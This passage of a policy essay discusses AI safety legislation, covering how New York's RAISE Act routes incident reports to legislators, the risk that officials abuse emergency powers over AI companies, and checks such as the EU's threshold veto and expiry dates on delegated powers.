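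Findings then have to reach people who can change the law. The New York State Senate's published version of the RAISE Act names nine recipients for the office's yearly report, including the governor, the leaders of both parties in each chamber and senior members of two technology committees. With so many recipients, it would be difficult for all of them to claim they hadn't seen it. But the report combines incidents and removes companies' names, and an attack in January 2028 might not appear in it until January 2029.

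New York's office may pass individual reports to other parts of government sooner, but it decides when to do so. A better law would require it to brief committee leaders within, say, 30 days of any serious incident, in private if necessary. It could then require the committee to hold a hearing and state publicly whether it intends to change the law, though legislators could still decide to do nothing.

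### Could officials abuse these powers?

A government with the power to act quickly against dangerous AI can also use that power against a company it dislikes. Winter and Bullock take this risk seriously because of the dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic. In their view, the government appears to have used powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish the company for lawful positions in a contract negotiation. Yet the same powers, such as forcing a company to modify a model, might be essential in a real emergency. They therefore left broader emergency powers out of their proposals.

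A related objection is that nobody elects the officials who write an agency's rules. Winter and Bullock accept that flexibility and democratic control often conflict. For example, an agency can respond faster if it skips public consultation, but the public loses its chance to comment. They reply that legislators can limit the powers they delegate, and that an unprepared government is more likely to take drastic, undemocratic steps in a crisis.

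Their reply is convincing for powers to collect information or revise a threshold. An official who abused New York's rule-making power could burden companies with paperwork but couldn't shut down a model. The reply is much less convincing for the emergency shutdown power that California's agencies have recommended. A well-drafted trigger would help there, because legislators would choose the event and the response, and officials would establish the facts. Shutdown orders should also expire quickly and be open to rapid challenge in court.

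The EU adds a political check. If the Commission changes the computing threshold, the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, has at least three months to block the change. Either can also revoke the Commission's power. Congress can't copy the power to block changes exactly, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that a single chamber can't veto an agency's decision. To block a change, Congress would have to pass a new law, which the president could veto. But it could set an expiry date for the agency's power, so that officials who had misused it would need legislators' consent to keep it.
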